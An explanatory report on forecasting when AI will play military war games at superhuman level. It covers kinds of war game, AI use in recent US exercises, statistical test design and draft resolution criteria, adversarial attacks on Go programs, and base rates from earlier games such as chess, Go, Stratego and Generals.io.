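# Forecasting when AI will play military war games at superhuman level

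## What a military war game is and what playing one involves

A military war game is a simulated conflict, without real troops, in which players make decisions and face the consequences. They may push counters across a map, type orders into combat software, or argue around a table about what a foreign government would do next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) dates the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s. Two officers, von Reisswitz and his son, wrote rules for manoeuvring armies in miniature and showed their game to the chief of the Prussian General Staff in 1824. He introduced it to the army, and other countries soon copied it.

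Computer programs beat the best humans at chess and Go years ago, and armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into war games. When AI will play war games far better than the best human players depends heavily on the kind of game, because the term "war game" covers exercises that have little in common.

### Who takes part, and why

Every war game has players and an adjudicator. A player studies the situation, chooses moves and deals with the results, which are determined by the adjudicator. The adjudicator can be a person, a rulebook or a program. If a player sends a submarine against a convoy, the adjudicator determines how many ships sink, perhaps by rolling dice against a table, running a simulation or asking a retired admiral. The game also has a sponsor, often a senior officer or official, who brings the problem that the game should help with, usually secures the funding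 and receives the findings.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also requires friction, meaning something that makes the decisions hard. Friction usually comes from an opposing side, but it can also come from scarce supplies, missing information or scripted surprises. In many games, the opposing players are not simply trying to win, as chess players are, because they work under a game director who can hold them back so that play covers what the sponsor wants to examine.

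NATO's definition also requires that people make the decisions. A match between an AI and a human commander seems to qualify. If software makes every decision, as when an AI plays against itself, the result is simulation-assisted analysis, however many battles it runs. Allied Command Transformation excludes chess too, as a hobby game that teaches nothing about contemporary conflict. AI researchers tend to use the term more broadly and count chess as a simple war game. Their usage helps a forecaster because AI players have a long record in chess and Go, but no defence ministry would take a chess victory as evidence that a program can command a fleet.

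Training was among the first reasons for playing war games. The Prussian chief of staff is supposed to have exclaimed in 1824, "This is not a game! This is training for war!" Officers practise making decisions in a setting where their mistakes kill nobody. Other games test a plan before anyone has to carry it out. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days, using 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days. Germany had won the game by then, and Britain reworked its plans afterwards.

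Leaders also use war games to explore decisions they have not yet made, such as what equipment to buy. Defense One (2021) reported that Admiral Mike Gilday, then head of the US Navy, called the 2021 game Global 14 a "gut check" on how the Navy would fight and with what. These purposes overlap. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit had players command convoy escorts while peering through a screen that hid most of the board, much as a real captain would have seen little of a night battle. The unit inferred from the games that German submarines were probably slipping in among the merchant ships and attacking from inside the convoy, which proved correct. It then used its games to train officers about to go on escort duty.

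A newer use of war games comes closer to scoring the players. The U.S. Naval War College announced in *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers* (2026) a programme that will put candidates for admiral through war games to help judge their fitness for promotion. This is in some tension with the usual advice, found in both the British and the NATO handbooks, that players should feel free to fail.

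The British ministry also warns against reading too much into any single game. Players make different choices in the same situation, and chance affects the result, so one run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Some organisers therefore repeat the game. The U.S. Naval War College's *U.S. Naval Forces Europe & Africa Launches Euro-Atlantic War Game 2026* (2026) reports that the designers of a 2026 naval game compared several dozen runs. Most sponsors care more about insight than about who wins, which makes performance awkward to score.

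### Rules, improvisation and the levels of war

Designers have usually placed war games on a single line running from rigid to free. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in war games and found that this line runs two questions together. One can ask how much freedom the players have, and separately how much the adjudicator has. (Matlin and colleagues also expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day.) Their two questions give four kinds of game:

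| | Adjudicator applies fixed rules | Adjudicator improvises |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from fixed moves** | Original Kriegsspiel | Free Kriegsspiel |
| **Players improvise** | Diplomacy, with negotiation | ISIS Crisis |

Kriegsspiel, German for "war game", was invented in Prussia. In the original version, players moved pieces according to the rules and an umpire used tables to work out the results of the fighting. Free Kriegsspiel, which took hold in the 1870s, kept the pieces but dropped most of the tables, so an experienced officer decided what happened and explained why. Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers before the First World War. Its players may promise, threaten and lie to one another in any words they like, but they then write orders of a few permitted types, and the rules alone determine the outcome. ISIS Crisis is a matrix game, in which a player proposes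 any action and argues why it should succeed. The other players object, and a short debate leads to a ruling.

In this report, a closed war game has a fixed list of moves, and rules or software settle the outcomes. (The British ministry uses "closed" for a game that hides information from the players.) Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, built a good small example for the German armed forces. One player defends the Baltic States against an aggressor for ten rounds. In each round, either side may play up to three cards, and each card changes scores for escalation, morale, communications or resources. A computer can check all the conditions for winning and losing. To win, the defender must hold at least four of seven strategic locations at the end, with morale and communications above 30 percent and resources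 above zero throughout. If escalation reaches ten, both sides lose.

In an open-ended game, such as ISIS Crisis, players may propose any action and the adjudicator uses judgment to decide the result. A computer cannot check that result in the same way, because the only standard may be what the experts in the room found convincing. Most professional war games fall between the two, with rules for some things and expert opinion for the rest. Many also use a professional simulation, which is combat software that armed forces use for training or analysis, such as Command: Professional Edition. The software may settle outcomes itself or supply figures that a human adjudicator accepts or overrules.

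Games also differ in the level of war they depict. At the tactical level a player fights a single engagement, like the escort commander hunting a submarine. The operational level covers a campaign, in which the player links many engagements and has to get fuel and ammunition to the right place in time. At the strategic level the player decides what the war is for, what to risk and when to stop. U.S. Strategic Command (2026) sponsored a strategic game in March 2026, in which more than 200 participants spent five days looking for ways to calm an international crisis. Some writers add a fourth level, grand strategy, which combines military force with diplomacy.

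A war game's level is only loosely related to how open-ended it is. Higher-level games tend to be more open-ended because nobody has a reliable table for how an ally's parliament will react to losing a ship, whereas engineers can measure the range of a missile. But the board game Diplomacy is strategic and has rigid rules, and an umpire can improvise the outcome of a skirmish.

### Two large games and what AI did in them

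The US Air Force's GE 26 war game ran for two weeks in Alexandria, Virginia, ending on March 27, 2026. The initials probably stand for Global Engagement, the name of a March 2026 game in Air University's *Past, Future and Recurring War Games*. More than 150 people took part, including leaders from Pacific Air Forces and planners from allied countries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). They completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, so the two-week event covered about one week of simulated war.

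GE 26 was also the first use of WarMatrix, a system that connects the Air Force's existing combat models and data and uses AI to speed up analysis. Simulations informed the adjudication, but people controlled both planning and rulings. It is hard to tell how much time the AI saved, because the account was written by the Air Force's public affairs office and gives no figure. At the end of 2025, the Air Force was looking for technology that could run simulations 10,000 times faster than real time, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026).

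Global 21, at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, was bigger, with over 700 participants and nine days of 20 hours each. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, call it the largest and most sophisticated game in the college's history. In the college's traditional format, players write orders for their forces. Adjudicators then carry out the orders, acting as competent subordinate commanders on both sides, and experts determine who won each fight before the next turn begins. Play usually pauses overnight for this adjudication. Global 21 added a suite of detailed simulations to help determine whether forces could find and track certain ships. Running and checking such simulations takes time and people, which made the usual schedule harder to keep, so the organisers had a few players stand watch to make tactical decisions during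 adjudication.

The analysts used the AI in Global 21. They fed game data into MAGE, a system developed by the Air Force Wargaming Institute, to help pick out findings relevant to the game's research questions. They kept those findings separate from their own and compared the two sets. They also tried several language models. Compton and colleagues call all such tools "super intelligence", a label that does not imply superhuman play. They report that the tools can have difficulty identifying which player decisions mattered, and that the new technology required more computers, staff and floor space.

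AI can do several jobs in a war game besides analysis. A few seminars at the Army War College have used language models to speed up adjudication, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). AI can also play. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for US Marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. AI players are attractive partly because good human players are busy and expensive to fly in, as CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out. A general, for example, may not have a day to spare for a think tank's game.

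### Two families of AI player

An agent here is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents of the older family learn by self-play. The agent starts by playing badly, often at random, against a copy of itself. After each game, the training software makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. The opponent is always at the agent's own level, and after very many games the agent may be strong. Designers usually add search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. Checking every possibility soon becomes impossible. With 20 options at each step, looking six steps ahead means examining 20⁶, or 64 million, lines of play. War games can have far more possibilities because many units move at once. Ten units with ten options each allow ten billion combinations in a single turn. Practical search methods therefore sample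 the possibilities and mostly examine moves that have looked promising so far.

Self-play suits closed games because it needs a fixed set of moves, a clear result to learn from and a simulator fast enough to play the game over and over. A simulator running at 10,000 times real time gets through a day of combat in under nine seconds, whereas playing Global 21 once took nine days and 700 people. Matlin and colleagues warn that these methods can solve the game they are trained on very well and still perform poorly in a new scenario, a weakness that matters for military use.

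Language-model agents differ in that they need no practice at the particular game. A language model is a program that can write because it has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. The agent reads a description of the game's state and writes its move, often using tools such as a map or a calculator. Hogan and Brennen's *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system of this kind for games in which players aren't limited to a menu of moves. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes later games for the US intelligence community in which people played alongside and against Snow Globe's simulated characters.

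Language models are well suited to open-ended games, where a move and the ruling on it are each a few sentences of argument. They can also play closed games. Weller and colleagues had one choose the aggressor's cards in their Baltic game. They found it limited at simulating a complex adversary, but the model they used is now very old. Matlin and colleagues see little advantage for language models where the moves are rigid, and they expect more from them in strategic games than in tactical or operational ones. Language models can also be combined with other kinds of AI. Cicero, an AI built by Meta to play Diplomacy, used a language model to negotiate and a separate component to plan its moves.

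### How to read a date forecast

Forecasters usually date an uncertain event by spreading probability over many years. For a delayed railway line, a forecaster might give a 10 percent chance that it opens by the end of 2028, 50 percent by the end of 2031 and 90 percent by the end of 2040. If F(t) is the probability that the line has opened by time t, the median forecast is the date at which F(t) reaches 0.5, here the end of 2031. The span from the end of 2028 to the end of 2040 is an 80 percent range, because the forecaster leaves 10 percent for earlier dates and 10 percent for later ones. The range extends much further above the median than below it because railway projects can slip by a decade, while the line cannot open until the track is laid.

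This forecaster put half of the probability after the median of 2031, so an opening in 2035 would not prove the forecast wrong. People often misread the median as a prediction that the event will happen in that year. Some forecasts have no median. If the forecaster thinks it 60 percent likely that the government will cancel the line, F(t) never rises above 0.4, so there is no date by which the line has an even chance of having opened, even though it may well open. Some questions therefore ask for a date on the assumption that the event will happen, which makes the answers earlier.

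A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how the question is settled. For the opening of a train line, these would specify whether a test train or half the line counts, and whose announcement is final. Without them, two forecasters who disagree by five years may just be using different definitions of "opening". War games leave far more room for misunderstanding, since "AI beats the best players" could refer to ten rounds of the Baltic card game or to commanding one side in Global 21.

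## Deciding what would count as superhuman play

Changing the definition of superhuman play can move the forecast date by years, as happened with Go. If beating one of the world's best professionals in a match was enough, Go reached that level in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won such a match. A stricter definition, which also required that nobody could trick the program into absurd mistakes, had still not been met in 2024, when researchers kept beating the strongest open-source Go program with attacks that an amateur could fend off.

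Three tests cover most of what people might mean by superhuman play in war games. In the fixed-scenario test, an agent beats top players in a closed game on scenarios it trained on. For example, a developer could have an agent play the Baltic card game against itself for a month and then invite the best human players to play against it. The unseen-scenario test uses a professional simulation and scenarios the agent has not seen. In the open-ended test, the agent must outperform expert teams in open-ended games, judged by a procedure everyone agreed on beforehand.

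The tests probably get harder in that order, but they might not. For example, a language-model agent might impress a panel of retired generals before it can win a tank battle in a simulation. In each test, the agent has to be reliably better than the best available humans, and much of that standard still has to be defined.

### Which humans the agent has to beat

War gaming has no world ranking like the one in chess, so a forecaster has to choose which human opponents to measure an agent against. Serving officers know how real forces fight, but many will have spent only a few hours with the software, and an agent could beat them just by knowing the game better. Tournament winners have learned how to win in the software, including with tricks that would fail in a real war. Professional analysts may know how the combat models work internally. In a big game, the human side is a team, with one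 person tracking fuel and another tracking submarines, whereas a single agent may run everything.

For closed games and simulations, tournament winners are the best people to compare an AI with because they have practised the skill the test measures. Open-ended games rarely produce a winner, so the nearest equivalent is a team of experienced officers and analysts who have worked together before.

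One source of opponents is the Commandant's Cup, an annual war-gaming tournament for US and allied forces. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Road to the Commandant's Cup Wargaming Tournament* (2026) describes four online qualifying rounds, open to up to 1,000 players, and a four-day final in Washington in April 2027. Each round uses a different game, starting with Napoleonic battles and ending with near-future coastal fighting. Invitations to the final go to teams whose members share a higher command, so some of the best individual players can miss the final because their colleagues are weak.

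### Information, time and preparation

A program usually reads the state of a game directly, while a person has to find it on a screen. The program should therefore receive only what its side could know, which excludes the positions of hidden enemy units. In real-time games it also needs a limit on how fast it can give orders, or it may win on speed, as critics said of DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar. Turn-based games mostly avoid this problem.

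A definition of superhuman play still needs a rule about thinking time. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the open-source program KataGo by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that the program had to stop computing during Shin's turns. In even matches against AI in 2016 and 2017, top professionals won one game out of eight. Shin's victory would have given the wrong answer to a question that asked only whether AI can beat the best human in a match.

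The simplest rule for war games is to give both sides the same time per turn, but this favours the agent when turns are long. The Cup's organisers expect a player to complete a turn every 24 to 48 hours, although a pair of games needs only three or four hours of play. A busy officer will use a few minutes of each turn, while a program can compute for the whole two days. Organisers can narrow this gap by having each game played in one sitting, and they should publish how much computing power the agent used.

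Organisers also have to decide whether people may study the agent before playing it. Chess players prepare by studying their opponents' old games, and an agent may have learned from thousands of human games. If its opponents have never seen it play, some of its wins may come from surprise. Letting them practise against a copy for a month makes a win stronger evidence of superhuman play, and probably delays the date when an agent first meets the standard.

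If human players may consult AI during the match, one could pass on the moves of a program as strong as the agent, and the agent could not reliably beat that player. It makes more sense to allow AI in preparation and ban it during play. The ban would be hard to enforce in the Cup's qualifying rounds, where people play on their own computers over five weeks and could secretly ask a language model for advice. A final in a supervised room gives a cleaner measure of human skill.

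### Swapping sides

Most war-game scenarios are unbalanced, like most real wars. Suppose Blue wins 80 percent of games between equally good players. An agent that is no better than its opponents will win 80 percent of its games if it always plays Blue. If it plays each side equally often, it will win 50 percent overall, from 80 percent as Blue and 20 percent as Red.

The Cup does this through mirrored matches, in which two players play two games at once, each commanding Blue in one and Red in the other. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Road to the Commandants Cup* (2025), the organisers of the previous year's tournament decided each match by adding each player's scores from the two games. Adding scores helps when a scenario is so lopsided that Blue nearly always wins. Both players will win once, but the one who held out longer as Red can still come out ahead.

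For an AI match, this format would need one change: two separate copies of the agent should play the two games, with no communication between them. Otherwise, because the games run at the same time, a program could wait for its opponent's Blue orders in one game and copy them as Blue in the other, and do the same as Red. In a game without dice or hidden units, both games would then be identical, and even a very weak program would draw the match.

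### How many games it takes

A mediocre player can win a short match by luck. Two equal players each have an even chance of winning a best-of-three, so Shin's victory would be weak evidence of greater skill even if the terms had been equal. The number of games a proper test needs depends on how much better the agent is.

Suppose the organisers accept a 5 percent risk of declaring an evenly matched agent superior, which is the one-sided error rate. They also want an 80 percent chance of recognising an agent that really is better, which is the power of the test. If the agent's true win rate is p, the number of games needed is roughly

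n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

For a true win rate of 60 percent, the bracket is 1.235 ÷ 0.1, or 12.35, and squaring it gives about 150 games. At 75 percent, 23 games are enough, and the agent passes if it wins at least 16.

Players often express such gaps in Elo, the rating system used in chess. If a player wins a fraction p of games, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)) points. A player who wins 75 percent of games wins three for every one lost, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 190 points.

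| True win rate | Elo advantage | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | about 150 |
| 75% | 190 | 23 |
| 90% | 380 | 8 |

These numbers are practical for small digital games. A hundred and fifty games make 75 mirrored matches, which 75 people could play in an afternoon each. But 23 repeats of the nine-day Global 21 would last 207 days, and 150 repeats would last nearly four years without a break. The 2026 naval game whose designers compared several dozen runs had enough runs to detect a player who wins 75 percent of the time, but not one who wins 60 percent. If AI is only slightly better than the best humans at commanding one side in a game like Global 21, nobody will be able to show it by counting wins.

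The calculation also assumes that the games are independent, which is optimistic. If five people play 30 games each, the result depends heavily on who those five are. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of games per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. With m at 30 and a modest r of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so 150 games provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. Recruiting more players is therefore better than having the same ones play more games.

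Passing such a test shows only that the agent's true win rate is above one half. An agent that wins 16 games out of 23 might have a true rate barely above that, which few people would call superhuman. Winning 70 games out of 100 is stronger evidence, because at the same 5 percent error rate it puts the true rate above about 61 percent.

### Why a high win rate is not enough

KataGo has been far stronger than any human for years, but people have still found ways to make it lose to terrible players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. The attacking program repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo, rather than itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it predicted replies by querying KataGo's own network, which the researchers let it do for any position but without access to the network's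 inner workings.

The first attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. KataGo passed too early, when it evaluated its position as won, and the attacker then passed too and won on a technicality in the scoring rules. The attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

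So they trained another attacker against the repaired version, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training took. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72 percent of a 50-game sample when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

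The attacker lost to amateurs at Go. It beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would have beaten the attacker easily. One reason to be careful with Elo is that a single rating can't describe a loop like that.

People could also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned it from the game records and then, without computer help, won over 90 percent of games online against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players used the same idea against several other Go programs.

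KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The original attacker stopped working, but after more training it won 47 percent of its games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training, and tested two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. They found a successful attack on all three defences.

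| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 59% | 42% |
| New program, different network | not given | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. Every repaired version of KataGo lost less often than the original, and some attacks failed when the program searched deeply. The attacks also took between 9 and 26 percent as much computing as had gone into each version of KataGo in the table. The attack on the new program used more computing than the program's own training, which had been brief. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the newer attacks by hand, but copied another on the third try, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

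Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these weaknesses, since an agent that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. War-game agents trained the same way should be harder to protect than Go programs. Go has simple rules, no hidden information and a short list of legal moves, while a military simulation with hundreds of units and hidden enemies has many more places for a weakness to go unnoticed.

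Exploitability measures how much an opponent can gain by targeting an agent's weaknesses. It is the best result any opponent could get against the agent, minus the result if both sides played perfectly. When players swap sides, perfect players would each win half the time, so an attack that wins 97 percent of games shows that exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because a better attack may exist.

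A robustness clause is the part of a forecasting question that deals with this. Tseng and colleagues suggest two standards that it could use. An agent is "human-robust" if it doesn't lose games through mistakes that a reasonably skilled person would consistently avoid. Every version of KataGo they tested failed, because an amateur would simply have captured the small group inside the ring. The other standard is the amount of computing an attacker needs, which suits a written rule better because someone can measure it. No test can prove that an agent has no weaknesses, so the clause has to set a budget and a deadline. For example:

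> After the match, a team of expert players and a team of AI researchers have access to a frozen copy of the agent for 90 days. The researchers may use up to 10 percent as much computing as it took to train the agent. The agent fails if either team finds a method that wins more than half of 100 new games against it, with sides swapped and the agent running at its match settings.

By this standard, the May 2024 version of KataGo would have failed even when examining 65,536 positions per move, because the attack in the table used only 9 percent as much computing power as it took to train that version.

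The clause is arguably unfair, because nobody can freeze a copy of a human champion and attack it for three months, and a champion would probably have weaknesses too. But armed forces have good reason to care about weaknesses an enemy could find. Software can leak, and Pelrine's wins show that a person may need only the records of earlier games to exploit a weakness. A forecaster can address the objection by giving two dates, one with the clause and one without.

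### Sample resolution criteria

On a forecasting site such as Metaculus, which has hosted a question about AI and Diplomacy, the criteria for the fixed-scenario test could read:

> The question resolves Yes on the first date when an AI agent has scored at least 70 points in 100 games of a closed two-sided war game. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. The opponents are at least ten people who reached the final of a tournament in that game or finished in its top 5 percent. The agent may have trained on the scenarios. Each opponent plays both sides of every scenario equally often. Both sides get the same information about their own forces and the same time per turn. The humans have had a copy of the agent for 30 days and use no AI during play.

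An agent with a true win rate of 75 percent would pass this test about nine times out of ten. The test is easier than it looks because developers can choose the game, and a simple game with a dozen regular players would qualify. A stricter version would name the game or require a tournament with at least 100 entrants.

The unseen-scenario test can keep the same scoring and match conditions, with these changes:

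> The game is Command: Professional Edition or another simulation that armed forces use for training or analysis. The 100 games cover at least 25 scenarios, written by people with no ties to the developer and kept secret until play begins. The opponents are tournament finalists or professional analysts with at least 200 hours of experience in the software. Both sides receive the same briefing, and nobody retrains or adjusts the agent between games.

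Keeping the scenarios secret prevents a developer from training the agent on the test. The number of scenarios also matters because an agent might do well in two or three new ones that happen to resemble those it trained on. The test would not need new software, because Marine Corps University already offers Command: Professional Edition on the online platform that hosts the Cup's qualifying rounds.

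The open-ended test has no score to count, so it has to rely on judges:

> The question resolves Yes on the first date when an AI agent has outperformed expert human teams in at least 16 of 23 open-ended scenarios. In each scenario, the agent and a human team play the same side in separate games, against opponents of similar experience and under the same adjudicator. Five independent experts read records of both games and vote for the better performance. The records are rewritten in a common style so that the experts cannot tell which one is the AI's. The organisers publish the judging guidelines before the first game.

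This test takes 46 games, so in practice it would have to use seminar games that last a day or two. Sixteen out of 23 is also weaker evidence than 70 out of 100. A bigger worry is that the judges may reward a plan that sounds good over one that would work. Rewriting the records in plain prose removes some of a fluent writer's advantage, but the judges may still find a bad idea persuasive. Passing would show that experts prefer the agent's decisions, and an open-ended game can't show much more than that about human players either.

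## How long earlier games took to fall, and how far war games resemble them

A forecaster with little direct evidence about war games can start from a base rate, meaning how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. The obvious cases are other games that AI researchers tried to win, eight of which are documented well enough to use.

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, but in the other six games players lack some information. Poker players hide their cards, and Diplomacy players hide their orders until everyone reveals them at once. In StarCraft II, a science-fiction video game, each side builds an economy and an army, and a "fog of war" covers whatever its own units can't see. Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight each other, has a similar fog. In Stratego, a board game, players see where the enemy's pieces are but don't know which piece is which.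 Generals.io is a small online strategy game with several thousand players.

| Game | First serious attempt | Level of strong humans | Clearly superhuman | Cost and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1949 | 1988 | 1997 (disputed) | AlphaZero: over $250,000, 44 million games |
| Go | 1968 | 2015 | 2017 (disputed) | AlphaZero: over $250,000, 140 million games |
| No-limit poker, two players | 2007 | 2016 | 2017 | Libratus: millions of processor-hours |
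| StarCraft II | 2017 | 2019 (disputed) | No clear case | AlphaStar: several million dollars with staff, up to 200 years of play per agent |
| Dota 2 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 (disputed) | OpenAI Five: 45,000 years of play |
| Stratego | 2007 | 2022 (disputed) | 2025 | DeepNash: $3 million to $4.5 million, 5.5 billion games. Ataraxos: under $8,000, 163 million games |
| Diplomacy | 1980s | 2022 | No clear case | Cicero: 40,000 human games with messages, plus self-play |
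| Generals.io | 2018 | 2025 | 2026 | About $2,000, 260 billion training steps |

The first column is the least certain, because it depends on a judgment about which early program was serious. For chess, the table uses Claude Shannon's 1949 paper, which laid the foundation for computer chess, according to Arizona State University's *Brilliant move*. The costs of AlphaZero (a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi) and AlphaStar are rough estimates from *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

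### The disputed dates

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws, but six games are far too few to show who was better. In 2006 a commercial program running on a PC beat the reigning champion without losing a game, which left little doubt that programs were better at chess than the best humans. The date when programs became superhuman at Go is open to dispute because people can still trick the strongest ones.

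StarCraft II is the most disputed case. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals by ten games to nil. Critics objected that AlphaStar could see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, while a human sees only a small window and has to keep moving it. AlphaStar could also issue bursts of fast, precise orders during fights. One of the two professionals later beat a version restricted to the window in a live game. A later version, with the window and a cap on its rate of orders, ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the public ladder. The best professionals were still better than AlphaStar when DeepMind stopped working on the game.

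OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4 percent of about 7,000 games against the public, but it played a reduced version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, call this performance superhuman. Anyone who thinks much of the skill in Dota 2 lies in handling all the heroes would disagree.

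In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's poker program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. Between sessions, it spent the nights repairing weaknesses that its opponents had probed during the day, which a war-game test might forbid. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, played 40 games in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. That is strong play, but many people in the league were not experts.

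### Stratego, first for millions of dollars and then for thousands

Stratego is the best guide to how a game with a lot of hidden information falls. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank becomes known only when it fights. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, wrote a Stratego program for a master's thesis in 2007, but programs stayed weak for years. Methods from poker didn't transfer, because a program can keep track of how likely each of the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em is, but not each of the more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces in Stratego.

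DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play, without search. DeepMind (2022) announced that it had reached "human expert level" and an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online games site, where it won 42 of the 50 games counted. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) are less impressed, pointing out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most good players had left Gravon by then, and that those who remained didn't know they were facing a program and so had no reason to look for its weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they built a rival program, but results from the 2023 World Championship support them. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games there and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

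A team of six at four American universities built the agent Ataraxos, with some funding from the US Office of Naval Research. It begins with two neural networks, one that arranges the pieces and one that moves them, and both learn by self-play.

With hidden information, plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies without settling. If two copies of a program are learning rock-paper-scissors and one plays rock too often, the other switches to paper, the first switches to scissors, and they never reach the even mix that nobody can exploit. Ataraxos avoids this through damping, which penalises play that strays too far from random and limits how much the networks can change in one update. The penalty and the permitted change both start large and shrink during training, so the agent improves quickly at first and then stabilises. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too soon, the agent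 improved rapidly but then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on games between copies of the finished agent, where the right answers are on record. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network to generate boards that fit what it has seen so far. It tries each candidate move on those boards, plays on for up to 40 moves with its own network choosing for both sides, and averages how good the resulting positions look. Call that average Q(a) for move a, and let p(a) be the probability that the move network originally gave the move. Leaving out a weaker pull towards random play, the search changes the probabilities to

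new probability of a ∝ p(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ 0.02)

If the network gives two moves equal probability and the search values the first 0.02 higher, the first becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely as the second. If those are the only moves available, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent. Ataraxos picks at random according to these probabilities because an opponent can work out the pieces of a player who always makes the same move in the same position.

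Removing p(a), the network's own preferences, from the formula lowered the agent's Elo rating from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it had with no search. Without them, the search found moves that worked only against the agent's own habits.

The researchers then paid Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and held the top ranking for over 600 weeks, to play 20 games across three weeks in 2025. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the players had been equal and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in only about one of every 3,900 such matches. The match tested Ataraxos against only one person, but it also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 World Championship.

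Sokota and colleagues used the same methods to build an agent for Barrage, a quick version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, and it won by smaller margins. With draws counted as half a win, the agent scored between 55 and 74 percent against three of the four top-ranked players without using search, and 67 percent in a rematch with Niemeijer using search. Chance plays a bigger part in Barrage than in full Stratego, as it does in many war games, so even a clearly better agent may never reach 85 percent.

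Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on the recollection of one of its developers. They estimate that Ataraxos used about one five-hundredth as much computing, measured by cost, or an eightfold reduction per year from 2022 to 2025. It also needed only about a thirtieth as many games, so faster software explains only part of the saving.

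### Generals.io and the value of a fast simulator

Generals.io resembles a war game more than most of the other games. Two players spread armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and each sees only their own squares and the ones next to them. Whoever captures the enemy's general wins. Each player can make only one move every half second, so a program can't win by moving faster.

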